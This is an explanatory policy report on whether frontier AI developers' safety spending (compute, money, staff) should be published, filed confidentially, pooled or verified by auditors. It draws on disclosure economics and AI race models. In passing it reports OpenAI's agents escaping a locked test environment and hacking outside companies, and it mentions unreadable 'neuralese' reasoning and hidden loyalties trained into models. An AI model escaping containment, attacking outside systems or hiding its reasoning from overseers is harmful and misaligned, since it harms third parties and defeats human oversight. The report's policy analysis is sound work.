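# Public disclosure or confidential reporting of AI developers' safety resources

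## The figures in question and who might see them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each gives part of its computing power, money and staff to making its models safe, and most of the rest to making them more capable and to serving customers. Outsiders rarely learn how large the safety part is. Developers choose whether to publish a figure, what to count in it and what to divide it by. The policy question is whether everyone should see such figures, or only a public authority that keeps them confidential. A third option is to give the public a reduced version, such as an average over several companies or a short statement whose underlying records an independent body has checked.

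### Compute, money and staff

*Safety resources* are the computing power (*compute*), money and staff that a developer gives to making its models safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic study of proposals to slow AI development, counts three kinds of work as safety research: alignment, which means getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend; interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model; and testing and evaluation. A wider count would include the software that screens customers' requests for misuse, which is not research but can use just as many chips.

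Of the three resources, compute is probably the easiest to check, because chips leave records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a developer could log every job's hours and chip type, then convert them all into hours of one reference chip, such as Nvidia's H100. Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). But safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model does, and Anthropic has warned that a share of compute does not measure the whole safety effort, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. For example, a team that spends its days reading transcripts of model behavior uses very few chip-hours, even though its salaries cost a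 lot.

A spending figure would include those salaries, but companies do not design their accounts to track safety. The research group Epoch AI sorted the operating expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else. It could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs, and safety is not one of its categories.

Staff can be measured by headcount or, better, by researchers' time. Outsiders have tried to guess at this from publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected research titles from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, used a Gemini model to judge whether each was about safety, and estimated how the proportion changed over time. It cautioned against comparing DeepMind with the other two, because an entry in an index of papers isn't equivalent to a post on a company's front page. Staff numbers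 also become less informative as AI systems take over research. IT之家 reported that, by Anthropic's own measure, its Claude models led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

All three counts depend on where safety work stops, which is hard to decide. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that no definition will track exactly which work advances capabilities, and they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that does advance capabilities. Dean and Larsen take the same position. A rule like that produces a low safety figure, because it classes a good deal of alignment research as capabilities work. A developer choosing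 its own definition, with its reputation at stake, would be tempted to define safety work broadly.

### A share of what?

A *safety share* is safety resources divided by a stated total, and the choice of total can move the result more than any change in the safety work. Dean and Larsen give an invented company as an example. Out of every 100 units of compute, it puts 64 into capabilities R&D (research and development that makes models more capable) and 4 into R&D with minimal effect on capabilities, which here can stand for safety research. Serving customers takes 21, misuse classifiers take 4, and 7 sit idle. Several safety shares follow from those numbers:

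| Total | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| R&D compute | 4 ÷ 68 | 5.9% |
| R&D compute plus misuse classifiers, counting the classifiers as safety | 8 ÷ 72 | 11.1% |
| R&D compute, if the company cuts capabilities R&D from 64 units to 20 | 4 ÷ 24 | 16.7% |

Suppose the company in the last row gives the 44 freed units to its customers and does exactly as much safety work as before. Its safety share of R&D compute nearly triples, while its safety share of all compute stays at 4%. The higher figure might fairly describe a company that has slowed down, but it does not reflect new investment in safety. Anthropic's own figure, about 6% for one week in July 2026, is a share of R&D compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), so it cannot be compared with another developer's share of *all*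 compute.

The date of a figure also matters, because a developer's total compute can grow quickly. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. The economist Gan (2026) cites that pledge in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* and models a scenario in which a developer's compute doubles every six months. At that pace, a company could keep such a pledge in full, but the chips that made up 20% of its total on the day of the pledge would make up little more than 1% two years later.

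### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Calls for a fixed safety share predate 2026. Besides OpenAI's pledge, Gan cites a 2024 appeal in which Yoshua Bengio and others asked that safety and ethical use get at least a third of AI R&D spending. Then in 2026, people inside the companies began to ask for ways to slow down.

In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, sent a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,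 OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company.

A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested tentative figures for the idea in *How to pace the US frontier*. Under one of their options, developers would spend at least 70% of compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including capabilities research. With limited exceptions, only work whose code and outputs the developer publishes would count toward the safety share, so that auditors wouldn't have to judge what is really safety.

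Then in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown outright. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, which has sped up progress sharply since about the summer, and a more capable swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He proposes three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek a global arrangement. Amodei says pacing means taking the time to align and safeguard models, with outsiders confirming that the work was done, rather than halting training.

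If slowing down means moving compute from one use to another, an agreement would limit how developers divide their compute, and somebody would have to check that division. Days after the essay, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes compute allocation as one of its three measures. Anthropic said it was reporting the measures for the public, third parties and governments. Gan calculates that moving compute from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% on a milder starting assumption. These results come from a model built on risk judgments and are not forecasts.

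### Four channels

*Public disclosure* is the simplest channel. A developer publishes its own figure under its own name, and everyone, including rivals, can see it and act on it. A customer can leave, a job applicant can go elsewhere, and a legislator can quote the figure in a hearing. Rivals can also respond with their own figures. This happened late in 2026 with a different measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a raw model predicts text. OpenAI published its record, and Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), remarking that developers rarely share such data.

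In a *confidential filing*, the developer gives the figure to a public authority that is barred by law or agreement from publishing it. The authority may well get more detail than the public would, since the developer has less reason to give vague numbers. But only officials can act on the figure, and only within their powers.

*Pooled publication* means publishing totals, averages or ranges for several developers without identifying any company's figure. Whoever collects the data sees each company's number, but the public might learn only that developers across the industry use between 3% and 10% of their R&D compute for safety. That could be enough for a legislator, who writes rules for every company at once. It is not much use to a customer or prospective employee, who cannot tell which developer is at 3%.

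With a *verified summary*, an independent body (an *assurer*) examines the developer's records and the public gets a short statement, for instance that safety work took at least 5% of R&D compute last quarter. People can then hold a named company to a checked claim without seeing the breakdown behind it. How far they can rely on the claim depends on what the assurer was able to see. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) treats public release of auditor-checked compute reports as ideal but less necessary than the audit. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have told the White House they will each hire an auditor for model safety by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish.

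A developer can publish some information and report the rest confidentially. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefits and risks of disclosure separately for capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and is intended to inform both public documents and private reports to regulators. The same approach would work for safety resources. A developer could publish the rough share of its resources that goes to safety and report the chip-hours privately to an official.

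### Who would receive a filing, and what the law requires

Three national or supranational bodies are the most likely recipients. One is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, which includes demanding documents and information and fining a developer that refuses. It must also protect the trade secrets it receives.

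The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It tests models and works on standards, and it relies on agreements with developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also needs developers' consent to access their models. Either body could receive a safety figure that a developer chose to share, but neither can require a developer to share one.

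No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to report how much compute, money or staff it gives to safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest among American laws. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It does not require figures on safety resources, and neither do the similar laws in New York and Illinois, which take effect on January 1, 2027.

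The EU AI Act requires developers to document the compute used to train a model, which is at best part of the total needed to calculate the share of resources devoted to safety. Developers that sign the Act's Code of Practice also promise "appropriate" human, financial and computational resources for the people who manage systemic risk. The Code does not quantify "appropriate" or call for a safety share. The AI Office could probably request a figure if it needed one to judge whether a developer was complying, but developers have no standing duty to report one.

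### The two claims

Most of the disagreement over channels comes down to two claims, and both could be true at once.

One is that publication gives rivals useful information. If a developer reports 6 million chip-hours of safety work and a safety share of 6% of R&D compute, anyone can work out that its R&D used 100 million chip-hours. With a new figure every month, a rival could watch for the start of a big training run. By comparing those totals with the models the developer releases, the rival could also estimate how efficiently the developer turns compute into capability, which developers guard closely. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted in November, Anthropic describes its "compute multipliers," techniques that get more out of the same chips, as a competitive advantage that is hard to replicate. A developer that publishes alone gives its rivals information and gets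 none in return, and if its safety share is high, they learn how little compute they need to put into capabilities to overtake it. On this view, a publication rule could penalize the developers that put the most into safety.

The opposing claim is that the public cannot hold anyone to account if only officials see the figures. OpenAI's 20% pledge was public, so the public has an interest in whether the company kept it, and no one outside the company can judge that without a figure. An official who learned in confidence that a developer had let its safety share fall to 1% might have no grounds to act, because no law sets a minimum. The official also could not tell anyone who did have grounds, and voters would not know whether the official had noticed. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it released its own numbers in September. In the statement that Wheatley quotes, it said that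 while the world considers slowing down, "we should do everything possible to minimize the gap" between what developers know and what the public knows.

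## What economic models of disclosure predict

One well-known economic model predicts that companies will publish the share of their resources that goes to safety even if no law requires it. If companies can prove what they disclose and pay nothing to disclose it, the wish to look good leads all of them to publish, even those with low shares. Frontier developers mostly don't publish their shares, so at least one of the model's conditions must fail for them. The effect of a publication rule would depend on which condition fails.

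### Why silence can give a developer away

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer and earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman can conceal any of the data but cannot misreport it, perhaps because a demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law would expose a lie. Milgrom showed that if reporting is free and the buyer can tell when data is missing, the buyer should assume the missing data is very unfavorable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman independently reached the same conclusion that year, and economists call this result *unravelling*.

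Economic models of disclosure predict that developers will publish in stages, starting with those that devote the largest share of their resources to safety. Suppose these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, and outsiders think better of a developer the higher its share is. If nobody publishes, outsiders can only assume the average, 10%, so every developer above 10% gains by publishing. Once they do, the silent developers are all below 10%, outsiders assume 5%, and developers between 5% and 10% have a reason to publish too. The assumed figure then drops to 2.5%, and the process continues until every developer that spends anything on safety has a reason to publish. Outsiders are just as skeptical of vague claims, so a developer that announces "at least 5%" when it could have given the exact number gets credit for only 5%.

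Outsiders also have to know that the developer has a figure to hide. A company that has never sorted its chip-hours by purpose can stay silent in good faith. A company hiding a share of 1% can pass for one of these. Anthropic's release of its figure in September 2026 probably weakened that excuse for other large developers.

### Adding the cost of telling rivals

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of publishing to the model. This cost can represent *proprietary cost*, the loss a company suffers because rivals learn from what it discloses. If the cost is fixed, unravelling stops partway. *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) summarizes the result, which is that companies publish only if their news is good enough, and the higher the cost, the better the news has to be.

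Suppose again that safety shares are spread evenly from 0 to 20%. Outsiders value each percentage point at 1 unit, and publishing costs *c* units. A developer with share *t* gets *t* − *c* if it publishes. If it stays silent, outsiders credit it with the average share of the silent developers, which is *t*/2 when everyone below *t* is silent. A developer at the cutoff between publishing and staying silent does equally well either way, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

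With *c* = 2, the line is at 4%. A developer at 10% gets 8 units from publishing and 2 from silence, so it publishes. One at 3% gets 1 unit from publishing and 2 from silence, so it stays silent. Outsiders correctly assume that silent developers average 2%, but they cannot tell a developer at 3.9% from one at zero.

| Cost of publishing (*c*) | Developers stay silent below | Proportion silent | Share that outsiders assume for silent developers |
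|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | none | – |
| 2 | 4% | one fifth | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | half | 5% |
| 10 | 20% | all | 10% |

Publishing leaves developers as a group worse off in this example, because outsiders' valuations average 10 units whether or not they see the figures, and each developer that publishes loses 2 units. If publication is good for society, the benefit must come from something not included in the example, such as people using the figures to get a developer to do more safety work.

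The example also assumes the same cost for everyone, whereas critics of publication expect it to be highest for the developers that put the most into safety. If publishing still costs 2 units for developers below 15% but 12 units for those above, the top group stays silent. That raises the average for silent developers, so more of the others stay silent too. Only developers between about 11% and 15% publish, and outsiders credit everyone else with about 9%. Silence is then only weak evidence of a low share, and even a developer that does no safety work is credited with about 9%.

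Delay can encourage disclosure because proprietary cost could fall over time, as Zhu points out in lecture slides on Verrecchia's paper. A year-old compute figure, for instance, is a poor guide to a training run now in progress. If waiting a year cut the cost from 5 units to 2, the dividing line would drop from 10% to 4%. Verrecchia found in later work, which *Discretionary Disclosure* also summarizes, that companies disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding it hurts them more. A safety share without an agreed definition is imprecise, so a developer can withhold it without looking very suspicious.

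### Unchecked claims and compulsory figures

All of this assumes that nobody can publish a false figure. Economists commonly make that assumption to keep problems of commitment and incentives out of their models, as Glode et al. (2018) explain. Without it, a developer at 3% can announce 15%. Outsiders who realize this ignore every announcement and treat every developer as if it were at 10%, and a developer that really is at 15% has no way to show it.

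Safety shares have a milder version of this problem, because a company can choose among several truthful figures. The invented company in Dean and Larsen's compute proposal could report 4%, 5.9% or 11.1%, depending on what it counted and what it divided by, and an assurer who checked only the arithmetic would approve all three. Unraveling therefore requires someone to enforce a common definition as well as honest numbers. Audits also cost money. A fee worth 1 unit would raise the disclosure threshold in the example by 2 percentage points, so a voluntary system with strict audits might have fewer participants but better figures.

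Even an accurate figure can distort the work it measures. Einhorn and Ziv (2007) argue in *Unbalanced Information and the Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities* that because accounts capture some activities more precisely than others, how a company operates is linked to what it chooses to disclose. Publishing the share of compute spent on safety would reward research that uses many chips over research that involves reading transcripts, regardless of which does more good.

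A mandate removes the option to stay silent. In the simple example with *c* = 2, this makes no difference to developers above 4%, which publish anyway. A developer at 3% drops from 2 units to 1, and one at zero drops from 2 units to −2. The whole burden falls on the developers with the least safety work, which are the ones the public most needs to know about. In the version where the top group faces a proprietary cost of 12 units, a mandate also exposes the low-share developers, but it hurts the most safety-minded ones as well. A developer at 15% drops from about 9 units to 3. The case for a mandate therefore depends a good deal on who bears the proprietary cost as well as on how large it is.

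A mandate might also reduce the disadvantage of revealing figures to rivals, since each developer would see its rivals' figures in return. A mandate alone would not stop developers from choosing definitions that make their figures look better, and it would give companies that used to stay silent a reason to do the same. Confidential filing reduces the disadvantage further if the authority keeps the figures secure, but customers and recruits then can't reward developers for figures they never see.

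### What rivals do with information in a race

Developers that learn about each other may change how carefully they work, which affects everyone. The models discussed so far include rivals only because they can harm the company that publishes.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Because safety slows a team down, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

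"Racing to the Precipice" compares three situations. In the first, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. In the second, each team knows only its own (private information), and in the third, all teams know everyone's (public information). The third shows most clearly how information can do harm. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ and the leader has chosen safety level *s*. To win, the second team has to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. The second team therefore gains by undercutting the leader whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut. That level is close to zero when the two teams are nearly equal in capability.

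With private information, by contrast, a team cuts corners when its own capability is low, because it is then probably behind. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
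| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always at least as safe when teams know nothing about capabilities as when they have private or public information. Whether public information is riskier than private depends on *μ*, which sets how widely capabilities are spread, and on the enmity between teams. Public information is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability. Private information is dangerous only when the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak, and that becomes rarer as capabilities spread out. Public information therefore raises the risk relative to private information when *μ* is high, and can lower it when both *μ* and enmity are low.

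The model's assumption that even the smallest lead is decisive is extreme. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models a race between two countries where luck also affects who wins. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead in performance improves the odds. With a lead of 0.1, the stronger side wins 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and 88% at 20. In the case they plot, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private when decisiveness is above about 6 and safer when it is below. As luck matters more, closely matched countries that can see each other's capabilities have much less to gain from cutting corners and quickly stop doing it, while countries without that information adjust more slowly.

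Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. Better information might have prevented that race. The public launch of Sputnik, by contrast, spurred competition by revealing that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and an American satellite followed within four months. These examples were chosen to fit the model and do not test it.

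Where AI falls on this scale is uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one and when competitors anticipate rapid progress. Both descriptions seem to fit frontier AI, but they acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify. If it is high, telling rivals how close they are to each other could make them less careful.

### Does this apply to safety effort?

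In both models, the information is about capability. Each side chooses its safety level without seeing the other's choice, so neither model covers a company publishing its safety share and its rivals responding.

Some safety figures reveal capability. If a developer discloses both its safety chip-hours and the share of its R&D compute that goes to safety, rivals can calculate its total R&D compute. A percentage alone doesn't reveal the total, and rivals can already learn a good deal about capability by testing each other's released models. The race models are therefore a much stronger reason for caution about disclosing chip-hours than about disclosing rough percentages.

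Seeing a rival's safety effort can itself cause problems, as a small extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model shows. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5, the second team has 1.0, and enmity is at its maximum. In the original model, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. If the leader instead publicly commits to full safety, its score falls to 0.5, and the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.5. It will do so because losing is worth nothing to it. The chance of disaster is still about 50%, but the more careful team has lost. A developer that commits to a high safety share while its rivals remain free to choose theirs could be in a similar position.

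But rivals who can see each other's safety effort can also make deals, which neither model allows. A developer can promise to keep its safety share at 10% as long as its competitors do the same, but only if it can check that they do. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. *The IAEA Solution*, which models a technology race with shared risks, finds that a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, the pact works only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard. A deal on safety shares wouldn't need publication, because an assurer could tell the parties whether each had kept its promise.

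Secrecy can also do harm by leaving developers with mistaken beliefs about their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a competitor that overestimates its rival's capability invests too much in its own. A developer that wrongly believes its rivals have abandoned safety work might cut corners for a similar reason, and a published figure for their safety resources could correct the mistake. But if the rivals really have abandoned safety work, the figure would confirm the developer's fears.

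### How a figure could change what a developer does

In the disclosure models, outsiders automatically reward a high safety share. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who study "targeted transparency" (rules meant to change companies' behavior by making them publish specific facts), describe a longer process. The figure has to reach someone who cares about it and can compare it with something, such as another company's figure or an earlier promise. That person must also be able to act on it, for instance by going to another company or voting for a new rule. Then the developer has to notice that response, understand the reason for it and decide that doing more safety work is better than changing how it counts that work.

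The shares of resources that developers devote to safety are currently hard to compare, because developers don't define safety work or total resources in the same way. A regulator with confidential filings could demand comparable figures, but it might have no power to act on them. Customers can act on published figures, though many care more about price and quality. Skilled researchers are perhaps best placed to act, since they understand the figures and developers compete to hire them.

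Amodei (2026) gives an example of this last kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. "Almost without fail," he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said so. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

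The recruits in this story tell the losing company why it lost, which is the step that is easiest to overlook. This works only if people can connect a practice with a named company. Amodei runs Anthropic, and his essay defends its strategy of competing at the frontier while trying to raise standards there. He doesn't name the practices or the companies that responded, or say whether those companies changed what they did. His examples also concern practices that a company either has or lacks, which are easier to compare than percentages with different denominators. The account makes it plausible that recruits can put pressure on a developer, but it is weak evidence that a published safety share would have the same effect.

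### The case for making nearly all AI research public

*AI 2040*, a scenario and policy recommendation from the AI Futures Project, goes much further than publishing a few figures. It proposes that the United States and China agree to slow AI development and make AI research public. Dean, Larsen and Lifland, who helped write it, also wrote the more modest proposals for reporting compute. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls the idea "total research transparency." Almost all algorithms, code and experiments at the frontier would be open to everyone, which would also make safety resources visible. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, would stay inside secure data centers, along with much of the training data.

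One argument for publication is about who judges whether a model is safe. If only officials see the evidence, the only experts they can consult about the latest models work for the companies they regulate. Showing it to rival companies as well would help, since each has a reason to expose the others' recklessness, but they would all share a bias against regulating the industry. If the evidence were published, anyone could find a mistake. Outsiders could also search the records for breaches of an agreement. A company planning to cheat would find it harder to predict what the public would look for than to outwit a few overworked auditors.

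The plan's second most important reason for openness is that it would make it much harder for companies and governments to abuse their power, for example by training hidden loyalties into their models.

Openness would also reduce companies' incentive to race. They compete for better algorithms because secret ones give them an advantage. If every discovery became public at once, they would have less reason to take risks to get it first. The plan's example is "neuralese," a way for models to reason in internal signals that people cannot read. Each company has a reason to work on it in case its rivals do, even if all would prefer models with readable reasoning. Under full openness, they could see that nobody was making a serious attempt, and a company that went ahead would have to share the result.

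Ajeya Cotra supports the idea, drawing on experience at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes how METR prepared a report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI systems, with answers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR staff had to justify each question in advance by its connection to that risk, so they could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss everything the companies had shared, and new considerations quickly came up when more people joined the discussion. In a footnote, a friend of Cotra's compares the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door.

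A confidential filing with a fixed set of questions would have the same weakness. An official who receives a safety share each quarter learns that figure but nothing about what the form leaves out. A published share has this weakness too, but more people could ask follow-up questions.

The main objection to full openness is that it would help anyone developing AI in secret. The *Transparency Plan* very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithms would leak under full openness, 47% if researchers worked behind a security boundary and only redacted reports came out, and 14% if the researchers also could not leave. Its authors, who say they are not security experts, accept the leaks because they consider bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects. But in *Additional research for Plan A* they write that they remain substantially uncertain about covert projects and that many on the team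 had different intuitions. If covert projects are the greater danger, their reasoning favors more secrecy.

Readers commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* raised further problems. Published techniques might make existing models with downloadable weights dangerously capable. The race might continue, because being first could still be valuable even if the discovery is shared. Published research also can't be taken back if the policy proves to be a mistake. The plan itself warns of "safety theater," in which companies avoid research that might make them look bad, such as tests for misbehavior, because they could not hide the results. Cotra adds a political obstacle, which is that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system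 built on outside auditors.

A safety share contains no algorithms, so publishing one would barely help a covert project, and a developer could stop publishing it if it proved harmful. For the same reason, publishing it would not change the race for secret algorithms or let outsiders check the quality of the safety work.

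## What developers have published and what a rival could learn from it

Frontier developers have published very little about their safety resources. The two best-known figures are OpenAI's 2023 pledge and Anthropic's estimate for a single week, released in September 2026. Rivals could learn little from either. They could learn more from a regular series of such figures, depending on how often the figures came out and how precise they were.

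### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and made its pledge of 20% of secured compute over four years. OpenAI did not say how much compute it had secured, so nobody outside the company knew how much 20% was. It also gave no schedule, so it could arguably have met the pledge by using a twentieth of the compute each year, or by using almost none for three years and a great deal in the fourth.

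OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, when its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote as he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." A few days later Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI released no figures that could confirm or refute these claims.

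That July, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge. OpenAI answered that the 20% had always been meant for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. That promise is much easier to keep, since those efforts could include the classifiers that screen customers' requests. The four years end in mid-2027, so OpenAI may still keep the pledge as it interprets it, but outsiders will have trouble telling without a total, a definition or a progress report.

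Rivals learned next to nothing about OpenAI's compute from all this, because they did not know the total either.

### Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and July 20. It excluded work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which it treats as a separate pool. IT之家 reported that Anthropic called the estimate conservative because of these exclusions. If work with both purposes used another 6% of R&D compute, a developer that counted it as safety work could truthfully have reported 12%.

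The release also gives a 12% figure. Secondary accounts disagree about what it measures, though the disagreement doesn't affect the 6% figure. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the R&D that AI systems carry out, which would mean that safety work gets a larger share where Claude does the research than it gets overall. EconoTimes describes it as the share of all R&D compute that goes to AI-driven R&D, whatever the purpose. The second reading seems more likely, because EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed two possible rules, one reserving compute for safety and another limiting the share available to AI research agents. A developer considering those rules would naturally measure both quantities.

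The release also included figures on how Anthropic oversees its AI agents, some of which concern safety resources. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers. That is a rough measure of staff attention, which a share of compute does not capture. Anthropic also disclosed that it had analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August. That number would probably tell a rival more about how heavily Anthropic uses its own models than the 6% would.

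According to Wheatley, Anthropic published the figures partly to give society a chance to decide how to use the information, and it set out its methods in detail so that other developers could take the same measurements. It described the measures as prototypes and acknowledged that comparing companies would require a common method and independent verification. Anthropic plans to have its outside evaluators monitor the figures, which it expects to shift if developers agree to slow down.

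Until those evaluators report, the 6% is one company's unaudited estimate for about a week. It cannot show whether the share is rising or falling, or whether that week was typical. The share would have been lower during a big training run and higher during a lull between runs. There is no particular reason to think that Anthropic picked a flattering week, but nobody outside the company can rule it out. The figure also doesn't cover other developers or measure the quality of the safety work.

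The release led to some public pressure. By late October Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, had included two items in a list of Anthropic's failings: its own finding that Claude led 26% of its AI development work, and its heavy use of compute to speed up R&D. In a long reply, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei treated both as ordinary business that predated the call for a slowdown. Critics could not have made the 26% point about a developer that had published no such figure. This disadvantage of publishing first is unrelated to trade secrets, and it may well influence other companies' decisions.

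### What the other developers publish

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable share of compute. The most systematic attempt to get developers to answer questions about safety comes from a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, which sent a questionnaire to eight companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Nine of the 34 questions were about safety practices, frameworks and teams.

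An expert panel then graded the companies on 35 indicators, none of which measures the share of resources a company devotes to safety. The closest indicators cover technical safety research and support for outside safety research. The index credits Anthropic with "substantial investment in technical safety research" but gives no figure.

The grades are a small test of the prediction that outsiders will assume the worst about a silent company. Answering the questionnaire was one of ten indicators for information sharing. Meta, which did not answer, got the lowest grade in that category, a D−. But DeepSeek, which did not answer either, got a C−, the same as Z.ai, which did. The panel considered much other evidence, so failing to answer one questionnaire did not lower a company's grade much.

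In August 2024, members of Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team wrote that the team had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year. It had therefore nearly doubled, since 1.39 × 1.37 is about 1.9, but they did not say how many people it started with. Readers can tell from growth rates like these whether a team is expanding, but not whether it has ten people or a hundred.

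Since September 2026, developers have mostly disclosed information about capabilities, chiefly the records of pretraining loss that OpenAI and then Anthropic published. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to adopt limits based partly on loss and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan adds that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A rival could surely do more with that than with the percentage of resources a developer devotes to safety. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely but published their loss records anyway, which suggests that they don't regard every such comparison as too damaging to publish.

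### What developers say against disclosure

Nearly all of developers' public objections to disclosure concern information other than safety resources. The closest any developer comes to objecting to disclosure of safety resources is Anthropic's warning that a share of compute doesn't represent the whole safety effort. Anthropic still published the figure, and its warning is a reason to read that figure carefully.

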